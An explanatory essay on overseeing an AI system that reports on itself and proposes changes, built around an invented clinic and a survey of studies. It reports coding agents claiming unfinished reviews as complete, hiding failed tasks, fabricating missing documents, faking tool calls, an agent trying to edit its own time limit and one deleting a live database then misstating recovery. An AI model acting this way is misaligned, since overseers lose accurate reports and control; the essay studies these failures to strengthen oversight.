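# Human oversight when an AI system reports on itself and proposes changes for approval

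## What one operator is asked to supervise

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring its behavior and outputs, and stepping in when something looks wrong, to reduce the system's risks. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that oversight must be deliberate. Someone must have the job, along with the training and time to do it, and the job should be judged by whether harm becomes less frequent and less severe. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for high-risk systems.

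Jobs like this existed long before language models. By the early 1980s, automation had created many jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do" (National Research Council, *Supervisory Control Systems*, 1983). HFES, the professional society for human factors and ergonomics, lists such a supervisor's tasks as planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. An AI system that runs a service can also take over the diagnosing. It reports on its own condition and proposes changes, and one operator reads the report and approves or rejects the changes.

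Here, a self-report is any account the system gives of its own actions, condition or results, including diagnostics, summaries and stated reasoning. A proposal is a change the system proposes that takes effect only if the operator approves it. A log is a record of actions and their results that the surrounding software, not the AI system, writes. Logs can supply independent information, which is information whose source, selection and wording the supervised system does not control.

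### A clinic with one administrator

This section uses an invented clinic with invented numbers as its example. An AI system runs the clinic's records service, which stores patient files, answers searches and makes backups. The clinic's only administrator has 10 hours a week to review the system. Each week it sends her 40 proposed changes, of which 2 are harmful. She doesn't know which ones are harmful or how many there are. A change is harmful if the clinic would be worse off with it than without it. This includes simple mistakes, so the example doesn't depend on the system pursuing an aim of its own.

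Ten hours over 40 proposals comes to 15 minutes each. Over a year she will answer 2,080 of them, 104 harmful.

Most of the proposed changes are dull. Some concern storage, such as moving scans older than two years to a slower disk. Others concern log retention, such as how long the software keeps the record of who opened which file, or alert thresholds, such as how many backups must fail in a row before her phone rings. A few concern the system's own permissions and instructions, such as which folders it may write to or the standing text that sets what goes into its weekly report.

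### The approval cycle

Every proposal belongs to a cycle of six steps.

| Step | At the clinic | What the administrator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The system reads disk use, error counts and backup results | Nothing, unless she opens the same meters herself |
| Diagnose | It traces slow searches to a nearly full disk | The system's explanation |
| Propose | It drafts a change and a case for it | The text directly, and the exact settings if the software displays them; the reasons only in the system's words |
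| Wait | The surrounding software holds the change back | Everything: the decision is hers |
| Act | The system makes the change | Nothing, unless a log records it |
| Report | It describes the result | The system's description |

The operator can fully observe only the step where the system waits for her approval. Even then, she approves a text rather than the action the system goes on to take. Unless she has a log to check, she learns whether the two matched only from the system's final report. That report also informs the next diagnosis. If this week's report records a repair as successful, next week's diagnosis starts from that assumption, so a wrong report can lead to later proposals that look reasonable on their own terms.

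Gaube and colleagues depict oversight as a separate loop around the work loop, in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, and intervenes. This is awkward at the clinic because most of what the administrator monitors is text the system wrote in its second, third and sixth steps.

### Before, during and afterwards

Approving each action in advance is one of several ways an operator can supervise an AI system. She could also let the system act freely while she watches, with the power to stop it, or review the record once the work is finished and correct what went wrong.

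Aviation has older names for the first two. Under management by consent, the automation pursues the goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's agreement before it starts the next phase; the early Airbus A320, for instance, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation carries on unless the pilot objects. The practical difference is what happens when nobody is paying attention. An absent operator brings the work to a halt under consent, and lets everything through under exception. (A present operator who approves without reading also lets everything through, and leaves a record of consent behind.)

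Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-level scale that later writers adopted or disputed. It runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing the whole job. The clinic is at level five, where the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, the computer acts unless the person stops it in time.

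A single number doesn't show which parts of a task are automated, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) argues that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. The paper splits a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. This describes the clinic much better than "level five" does. The system does almost all of the acquiring and analysing, and the administrator decides whether the chosen action is carried out.

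Reviewing an AI agent's steps afterwards catches errors that a yes-or-no decision on its result can miss. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a case from a computational biology laboratory. Researchers had asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. The agent passed because its numbers were within tolerance. When the team later reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

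Such reviews require a lot of reading. Passi and Singh also cite a system of five cooperating agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find the answer. An administrator who read that much for each of 40 proposals a week would read nearly 290,000 words.

Passi and Singh sort these activities a little differently. They count mandatory approval points as part of monitoring, and they add steering, the limits and guidance that people set before the system starts. Steering matters at the clinic because it consists of permissions and instructions, which some of the proposals would change.

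Larger organisations divide oversight among several people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three roles: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system behaves over weeks, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, a radiologist, a developer and a compliance officer might fill these roles. One person can fill several, and the clinic's administrator fills all three in her 10 hours.

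### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi and Singh set out four things a person needs before oversight can work:

- **Knowledge** of what the system can and cannot do, and of how it tends to fail.
- **Observation** of what it actually does, including the intermediate steps and the assumptions behind them.
- **Control** over its behaviour, such as limits on its tools and data.
- **Timely intervention**: pausing, redirecting or undoing its work before errors compound.

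Intervention depends on the other three, because a stop button is of little use to an operator who can't tell what the system has done or when to press it.

On paper, the administrator does well on intervention and control. Nothing changes without her approval, and she decides before any damage is done, which is earlier than most monitoring allows. She is weak on knowledge and observation because she gets most of both from the system's self-reports, and AI systems sometimes report work they have not done. Passi and Singh found the same imbalance in the products they studied. Builders put their effort into intervention, and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did. As a result, they write, a human in the loop can "exist formally while failing substantively".

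Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring further, into three conditions: the relevant signs must be available to the overseer, she must notice them, and she must interpret them correctly. Failures to meet these conditions need different remedies. More training won't help an administrator whose screen never shows the failed backup. If she has stopped looking at the screen, adding information to it won't help.

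Both frameworks are arguments about what oversight requires. Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in one laboratory and on earlier research, while Gaube and colleagues tried their template on four cases, from hiring to automated insulin delivery. The list of conditions is good for finding what an oversight arrangement lacks, but neither group measured how much harm an overseer prevents when the conditions hold.

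### The right to decide and control over the decision

Someone can have the full right to refuse and still control very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows far more than she does and their interests don't clash too badly.

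In their model a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical at first. The boss learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, at a cost that climbs steeply as *E* approaches 1. The subordinate learns with probability *e*. An informed boss picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. An uninformed boss accepts whatever an informed subordinate recommends, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his favourite suits her. With the subordinate's wage set to zero, her expected payoff is

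*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of learning.*

The middle term is the rubber stamp. The subordinate has real authority with probability *(1 − E)·e*, whatever the organisation chart looks like.

This applies loosely to the clinic. If the administrator needs an hour to understand a proposal properly, she can understand 10 of the 40, so *E* is one quarter. The system always has its own information, so *e* is 1. She has formal authority over all 40 decisions, but the system has real authority over 30 of them.

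Rubber-stamping is the uninformed boss's best move in this model, and it can be the administrator's too. If she can't tell the proposals apart, approving all of them is better than rejecting all of them as long as the harm from a bad change is less than 19 times the benefit of a good one (38 are good and 2 are harmful). The harm is probably below that limit for a badly chosen disk, but it is above it for a change that destroys patient files. For the case where the boss can verify what she hears, Aghion and Tirole's basic model avoids this problem by assuming that the subordinate's preferred option always gives her some gain. The clinic's two harmful proposals each week violate that assumption.

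They also distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify without effort, from soft information, which the other party cannot verify and can treat only as a suggestion. A self-report without supporting evidence is soft information, but a log can make part of it verifiable.

One half of Aghion and Tirole's theory about employees seems unlikely to carry over to software. They find that a closely supervised subordinate puts less effort into finding good projects because he expects his boss to overrule him, but the clinic has no obvious need to keep its records system motivated. The half about information requires only that the system sometimes recommends a change the administrator would not choose if she knew all the relevant facts.

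A rational rubber stamp also differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation with less checking than it needs. The uninformed boss in the model has weighed the effort of finding out, whereas a person with automation bias skips a check that would have been easy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like an instance. In the study, twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and needs the user's approval before irreversible actions. One participant, who was ordering food, read in the agent's text trace that three items had gone into the cart and believed it, but the cart held two. The interface shows a live view of the browser next to the text, so the check would have taken a glance.

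In a later test, also with twelve people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster, but their accuracy stayed about the same, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. These groups are too small to show how large the effect is, but the results make it hard to assume that a clearer account of the system's work will, by itself, produce better decisions.

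Good performance probably makes the bias worse. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. The administrator receives 38 sound proposals a week, and nearly every approval she gives turns out fine. Approval fatigue and the slow loss of her own skill also tend to worsen the bias.

### Proposals that change the reports

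Of the four kinds of proposal at the clinic, those about the system's own permissions and instructions matter most, because they change what later reports will show. Suppose the system proposes leaving out of the weekly report any warning that clears itself within an hour, because such warnings waste the operator's time. That is true, and she approves. The next report lists 4 warnings, down from 19, and the service looks healthier. Nothing in the report is false, but she can no longer tell from it whether the service improved or the system just left more warnings out.

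Changes to log retention and alert thresholds can also limit what she can see, so they deserve some of the same suspicion. But a bad storage change doesn't affect her other sources of information, so she has a chance of noticing it next week. A bad change to the reporting instructions can hide its own effects and the effects of later changes. Widening permissions is worse in one respect, because the system may then be able to take actions without asking that it used to propose for approval.

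AI systems sometimes try to change their own limits. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments run faster. Under an approval cycle, the system would have proposed the same edit and explained that the experiment needed more time, which may well have been a good reason.

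The operator would then compare the system's description of the current state with its description of the proposed change. The system already has an advantage because it drafts the options, while the operator can only accept or refuse them. She can decide carefully, promptly and for herself, and still rely only on information the system wrote.

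## How far to trust the system's own reports

A report that "all backups completed" is evidence only if the system writes it more often when the backups completed than when they didn't. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how accurate such reports are when they come from coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands for a developer and then summarize what they did. The clinic's records system works in much the same way, so these results are the closest evidence the administrator has, although none of them come from a clinic.

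### Reviews that agents did not finish

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures overclaiming, which means reporting work that the system's own record shows it did not do. Its test, OverclaimBench, gave twelve models five dull but feasible tasks, each of which required reading a set of files and reporting on them. Two tasks used text and involved turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The other three used code and involved auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing infrastructure settings, and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship.

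The researchers did not break any tools or pressure the agents to lie. Each set of files fitted within the amount of text the model could take in at once, so agents that skipped files had not run out of room. The prompt also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

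Software recorded every tool call, and a file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the output. By this measure, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. A judge model compared each agent's final response with the list of files it had read. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the response was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that files were left unread.

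Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each task, to see whether the unread files mattered.

| What happened in the run | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| It left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| It left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| It left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

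Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that read something from every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, but their readers knew this. Finding a defect depended on reading the evidence for it. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and 1.8% of the rest.

Neither using more capable models nor adding subagents solved the problem of misleading reports. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead when they left files unread. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents (further copies working under the main agent), the agents covered more files. But between 83% and 100% of the reviews that still left files unread were misleading, depending on the model.

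These rates apply to long file reviews. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, mostly by trying drafts on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. On the other hand, their test for whether the model had read the files was very lenient. In 17.8% of the runs that counted as complete, the model read less than half of the lines.

### What a report of completion is worth

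Suppose an operator sees only the final response, and it reads as though the agent had finished. In the benchmark, 366 runs were complete, and 622 were incomplete without saying so (213 + 409). If every complete run also reads as complete, which is an assumption, the chance that such a report is true is

*366 ÷ (366 + 622) = 37%.*

Before reading the report, the operator would have put the chance that the run was complete at 366 in 1,140, or 32%. Reading it raises the chance to 37%. That figure favours the agents because it assumes that no complete run described itself as partial, and any that did would lower it. An operator who counts only explicit claims of a complete review does somewhat better, but at most 366 of those 775 claims, or 47%, are true.

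The result depends heavily on the model. Among models that attempted all five tasks, the same calculation gives 20% for GPT-5.6-terra and 54% for Claude Fable 5.

The 37% is so low because the agents seldom finished and because they reported completion almost regardless of whether they had. If the clinic's system finished 90% of its checks but hid the unfinished ones as often as these agents did, a report of completion would be true 92% of the time. That is only slightly better than the 90% the administrator could have assumed without reading the report. She would have reason to trust the system mainly because it usually finishes its checks, and she can learn that only from something other than its reports.

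### Unfaithful claims in ordinary work

OverclaimBench used tasks chosen to be tedious, whereas *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) looked at everyday work. The study used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to share, and sampled 435 reports in which an agent described its work. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another checked the verdicts. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that was false or went further than the records could support. The similarity to OverclaimBench's 37% is a coincidence, because that figure is the chance that a report of completion is true.

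To see what goes wrong, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims from cases where a user objected and the agent then conceded the point. They sorted the claims into eleven subtypes under four categories. A claim could belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly over 100%.

- **Overstated task success (69.3%).** An agent reported "Done" after sending its work to the wrong place, so the change the user had asked for never arrived.
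- **Misreported observations (13.3%).** An agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder held 10.
- **Faulty technical explanations (12.4%).** An agent named one audio component as the cause of a silent recording, although its tests had not isolated that component.
- **Misattributed evidence (8.3%).** An agent reported a fix as live and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version.

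In the largest category, the most common subtype was claims about work with a required part missing (110 claims). In another 71 claims, the system described behaviour that failed under a condition it had promised in its report to cover, and in 56 it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result.

An agent can accurately report making an edit and still be wrong that the edit fixed the problem. In one ordinary case, a user reported database errors about missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent found that its code discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

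Most of the unfaithful claims in the study, like this one, are based on something that did happen. An administrator who checks the log will find the edit and may take it as confirmation of the whole claim, even though it supports only a small part of it. Users needed a median of three more messages to sort out such a claim.

Yang and colleagues also built a program, FaithDetector, to find these faults. It uses the model GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the record of the work, guided by the four categories. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, it caught 87.0% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. These figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

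FaithDetector needs a complete record of the work, and it has so far been tested only against its authors' own annotations, which may contain some of the same errors. It can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, even though such installations normally create it. Using a model as the checker raises further problems.

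### Omissions and the pull of the plan

A report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the agent's stated plan, the log of what it executed, and its closing report across 5,851 SWE-chat sessions. The typical session had 59 actions and a report that made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Another model, given only the report, could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the type of each action.

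Any summary leaves things out, but these reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more in sessions where the developer later had to correct the agent's code than in other sessions. This should worry an operator, because they can't tell from a report's length whether the code is likely to need correcting.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps in their announced plans. An agent's report matched the log well when the agent kept to its plan, but tended to resemble the plan more closely than the log when it did not. They measured this on sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so they did not establish that the reports were false, and they drew no conclusion about intent.

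At the clinic, the plan is the proposal that the administrator approved. If the same tendency holds there, the final report will match the approved proposal most closely when the system did something else. A match would then be weak evidence that the system carried out the change as approved.

### Why published rates range from 1.7% to 80%

Other studies give much lower figures. A pull request resembles the clinic's proposals. It is a proposed change to shared code, with a written description, that someone accepts or rejects. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406, or 1.7%.

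The score had three parts: whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its language suited the type of task. Pull requests were flagged when they scored below a threshold set to catch only clear mismatches. On 600 pull requests that people had checked, the score caught 54.8% of the clear mismatches, and 74.2% of its flags were correct. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise 1.7% to only about 2.4%, so these errors can't be the main reason the figure is low.

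It probably lies in what they compared. Their score compares a description with the changed files, so it cannot show whether an agent ran the tests it reported running. They also counted partial mismatches as matches. An agent could write "this fixes the startup error" above a relevant, well-described edit that fixed nothing and still get an excellent score.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a model to find places in 20,574 sessions where a developer corrected or objected to an agent, and kept 16,118 episodes. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported its own work. This figure excludes reports that nobody challenged, which may include the worst ones. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, surveyed 73 experienced users about failures of delegated work. The failures that users rated most severe were also the ones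 they considered hardest to notice.

| Study | What counts as a fault | Counted among | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | An unfinished review that reads as finished | Unfinished reviews | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | Sampled work reports | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | A misreport that the developer objected to | Episodes of developer pushback | 22.58% |
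| Gong and colleagues | A clear mismatch between description and code | Pull requests | 1.7% |

For the clinic's weekly report, the 37.24% figure is the best starting point, because it comes from checking individual claims in ordinary reports. For the description attached to a proposal, 1.7% is better read as a minimum. Both figures combine results from products that differ widely. The mismatch rate, for example, was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin.

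It is unclear whether AI systems' reports on themselves are becoming more reliable. Tang and colleagues found that the rate of developer objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while misreporting made up a growing share of those objections. That share could have grown simply because agents' programming improved faster than their reporting.

### Why reports go wrong

The cause of a misreport determines what will help, but it is often hard to find. Tang and colleagues could not tell from the log what caused nearly half of the misreports they identified.

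Some false reports are honest errors, meaning that the report matches what the system had concluded. The agent with the missing tables may be an example, since its explanation was plausible until someone restarted the server. Many of the faulty technical explanations may be honest errors too. In such cases, a better test would have corrected both the work and the report. Honest error is a less convincing explanation for OverclaimBench, because the text the agent was working from already included a record of which files it had opened.

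A single fault can also damage both an agent's work and its report of that work. When a long task produces more text than a model can hold, many agents summarize the history, discard most of it and continue from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested two small models on invented office and coding tasks, where a separate ledger recorded what the agent was allowed to do. In 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, the agent recorded a permission it did not have. One summary treated a colleague's approval as valid after he had withdrawn it.

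Chu then reran the next stage from the handover, replacing the false permission with neutral filler. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. The larger drop comes from an analysis Chu had not planned. At the clinic, software would still hold back a change the administrator had never approved, but a summary containing a false approval could lead the system to report that she had approved the change and to base further proposals on it.

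Training may reward models for appearing to succeed. If a grader sees a convincing summary but not the work itself, a model may score lower for disclosing a gap than for hiding it. Smyth and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their results, but did not test it. The one direct piece of support they cite is that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. Models would then not have learned to distinguish finishing a task from reporting it finished, and the difference would appear only when the work became long and tedious.

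Then there is concealment of failure. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave eleven models 200 tasks with something deliberately broken: a tool that could not open a file, a file without the answer in it, or a download that could not succeed. They borrowed the idea of upward deception from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Let *Φ* be 1 for success and 0 for failure, *g* the user's goal, *R* the final report and *τ* the agent's actual steps. Agentic upward deception occurs when

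*Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g),*

that is, when the task has failed but the report makes it look like a success.

When agents could not open the file, they gave an answer without reporting the failure in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When they could not read the right file but a similarly named one was beside it, they used that file without saying so in 53.6% of cases. In the download tasks, some agents wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the original. They did so in 22.3% of cases when the download tool was missing and in 45.0% when the document did not exist. In one log, a search for a drug dose found nothing, yet the agent gave a specific dose.

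The definition does not mention intent, and Guo and colleagues argue that agents can behave this way without aiming to deceive, because they habitually produce complete-looking answers and treat some error messages as minor. "Deception" may therefore be too strong a word for some of these cases. The best evidence of deliberate concealment that Chu cites comes from OpenAI, which found summaries containing instructions to hide failures and invent missing data. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries during training and 0.27% of another's.

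An operator may not be able to tell why a system's report was false. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. By his account, the agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. The agent may have been hiding something or guessing. Either way, the false report could have made a recoverable loss permanent.

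### Stated reasoning is another self-report

Many systems display reasoning along with their answers. This reasoning is also text the system composes, not a direct view of what produced the report. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to exam questions and looked at the cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. These models are well over a year old, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems, but the results show that reasoning can seem complete while leaving out what decided the answer.

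A more basic difficulty by 2026 is that users often see very little of the system's reasoning. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separate reasoning text. That text was typically 40 characters long, which suggests it was a summary of the reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

Systems may also tamper with the record if they expect someone to inspect it, so a transcript can serve as a log only if the system cannot write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

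Stated reasoning is still useful for finding faults. Chu traced most of the invented approval requirements in one set of tasks to earlier reasoning in which the agent had decided that an ordinary action needed approval. If the clinic's system writes that it could not open the backup folder, the administrator should follow that up, but she learns very little from reasoning that mentions no difficulty.

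### Training and instructing systems to report honestly

If training causes part of the problem, better training might reduce it. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, describes a method that rewards honesty separately from performance. After answering, the model is asked to write a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and states whether it followed them. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer, so the model can admit a shortcut without losing reward.

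OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure is not comparable to the 80.4% in OverclaimBench, because it is a share of all attempts, including those where the model behaved well and had nothing to confess, while the 80.4% is a share of unfinished reviews only. A confession is also a self-report, and a model cannot confess to an error it has not noticed.

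OpenAI earlier responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do them. Results on later models are mixed. Guo and colleagues note that OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically against deception, and in their tests it never hid a failure when the requested document did not exist. But when it could not open a file, it failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases, the same as the average for all eleven models. Smyth and colleagues later found that the GPT-5.6 models, released after the training on impossible tasks, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

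Neither result comes from comparing the same model with and without the training, so the training may well have helped. But the results suggest that honesty about an impossible task doesn't reliably extend to a long and boring one. An operator should ask what kind of report a vendor tested before relying on the vendor's honesty figures.

Rewards for honesty can also go wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a system penalized only for false claims can score well by claiming less. They propose testing graders with three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate, and one so cautious that it denies real progress. A good grader would prefer the accurate one.

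The clinic's administrator can't retrain the system, but she can change its instructions. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report anything abnormal, the rate of hidden failures fell from 63.8% to 25.0%, from 83.3% to 50.0%, and from 77.5% to 30.0%. That is a large improvement from a few sentences of instruction, but the remaining rates are still far too high for her to rely on the system's reports.

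The layout of the report matters too. When Guo and colleagues stopped requiring answers in a fixed format, such as a choice among listed options, hidden failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. A weekly form that offers only "passed" and "failed" for each backup may hide failures in the same way. The obvious remedy is a third option, "could not check", with a space for the reason. The researchers did not test this, but it would be easy to try.

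### Marking a report claim by claim

An operator can't give a whole report one level of trust, because true and false claims appear side by side. A more useful unit is the single claim. Each can receive one of three marks:

- **Observed:** independent information shows the thing claimed, for the right object and the right time.
- **Inferred:** independent information shows something real, and the claim goes a step further.
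- **Unsupported:** no independent information bears on the claim, or what there is contradicts it.

Suppose the clinic's system makes five claims in a three-sentence report: "All seven nightly backups completed, and patient files can be restored. I checked all 12 staff accounts for unusual access. Searches are slow because the disk is 91% full."

| Claim | What the logs and meters show | Mark |
|---|---|---|
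| All seven backups completed | A completion entry for each night | Observed |
| Patient files can be restored | Completed backups, but no test restore | Inferred |
| The system checked all 12 accounts | It opened the records of 8 | Unsupported |
| The disk is 91% full | The disk meter reads 91% | Observed |
| The full disk is slowing searches | A full disk and slow searches in the same week | Inferred |

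The administrator can produce such a table in five steps.

1. **Split the report.** She puts each claim on its own line. Words such as "and", "so" and "because" usually join two claims that need separate evidence.
2. **Name the evidence first.** For each claim, she decides what record would settle it before she looks at any. Otherwise it is easy to accept whatever record the system happens to mention. For an action, she needs an entry showing that the system did it. For an outcome, such as "the files can be restored", she needs an entry showing that someone tested it.
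3. **Check that the evidence fits.** She makes sure it concerns the same files, the same version and the same dates. A healthy result from before a change says nothing about the change.
4. **Mark the claim.** The system can suggest which log entry supports each claim, which saves her time, but she opens the entry herself. A mark that the system gives its own claim is one more self-report.
5. **Act on the mark.** She can rely on an observed claim. For an inferred one, she asks for the missing test, such as restoring one patient file to a spare folder. She treats an unsupported action as not done until something shows otherwise.

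An unsupported claim may still be true. The system may have checked the other four accounts in a way the log doesn't capture, in which case the clinic needs a better log. A direct contradiction is more serious, and gives her good reason to recheck the claims she would otherwise have accepted.

With about 15 minutes per proposal, she won't have time to do this for every sentence, so she should begin with the claim that would change her decision if it were false. If the system proposes deleting last year's backups to free disk space, that claim is "patient files can be restored", and she should run the test restore before approving the deletion.

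## Setting up records and measurements the system does not write

A test restore is only worth the administrator's time if she runs it herself. If she asks the system to restore a patient file and it replies that the file came back intact, she has one more self-report. Most of what she could ask it to show her has the same weakness, so she needs a way to tell which evidence is really independent. Four questions do most of the work:

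1. Who produces the signal?
2. Who can alter it afterwards?
3. Who chooses which parts of it the operator sees?
4. Who interprets it?

Wherever the answer is "the system", a mistake by the system can reach the operator with nothing to contradict it.

### A misleading dashboard made of true entries

Suppose the clinic's system builds a dashboard from the backup log, which a separate backup program writes and the system can't edit. The dashboard has seven green ticks, one for each night's backup of the patient files, and every tick matches a real entry in the log. The backup program also copies the clinic's scans, and that job has failed nine nights in a row. The log contains all nine failures, but the dashboard doesn't show them because it has no row for scans.

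This dashboard passes the tests of who produces the signal and who can alter it, but fails the test of who chooses what the administrator sees. The log was already accurate, so she could check every tick against it and find nothing wrong. It would help if she wrote her own list of everything the clinic needs copies of, and the screen had a row for each item, including items with no entries.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

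A signal can pass all four questions and still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. On 28 March 1979, water pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but stuck open when the pressure fell. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and cooling water drained away for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

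The Kemeny Commission recounts that the plant added the light after the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. The light showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position, but nobody had tampered with it or chosen it to make the plant look safe.

The operators also misjudged how much water was left because they relied on the level in one tank. Steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water into that tank, so the level rose while the system as a whole was losing water. Worried about overfilling, the operators cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if they had not cut the supply, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

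They did have a measurement that responded to the leak itself, but operators who get used to an abnormal reading stop treating it as a warning, however good the instrument is. One of the plant's procedures treated 200°F in the pipe leading from the valve as a sign that the valve was open, and recorded readings reached 285°F. But the pipe usually ran at just under 200°F because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor thought the extra heat came from the valve having opened earlier.

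The general rule is to measure the effect and not the instruction. For a backup there are several places to measure:

- the backup program received the instruction to start;
- it finished without reporting an error;
- a copy of about the right size exists;
- a file restored from the copy opens and has the right contents.

The clinic cares about the last of these. The others are easier to collect, but a fault can occur between any one of them and the next.

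### Logs that the system can only add to

The most basic independent record is a log that the system can't rewrite. At the clinic, the surrounding software could send each entry straight to storage that accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions. The records system must not be able to log in to the account that controls this storage. The clinic would pay a storage fee, setup would take some hours, and the administrator would have one more account to look after. She should also keep control of how long the storage keeps entries, since a proposal to shorten log retention could otherwise undo this protection.

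Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in 2025. According to UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on controlling AI agents, a single credential gave the agent access to both the test database and the live one, and the agent's own account was the only record of what it had done.

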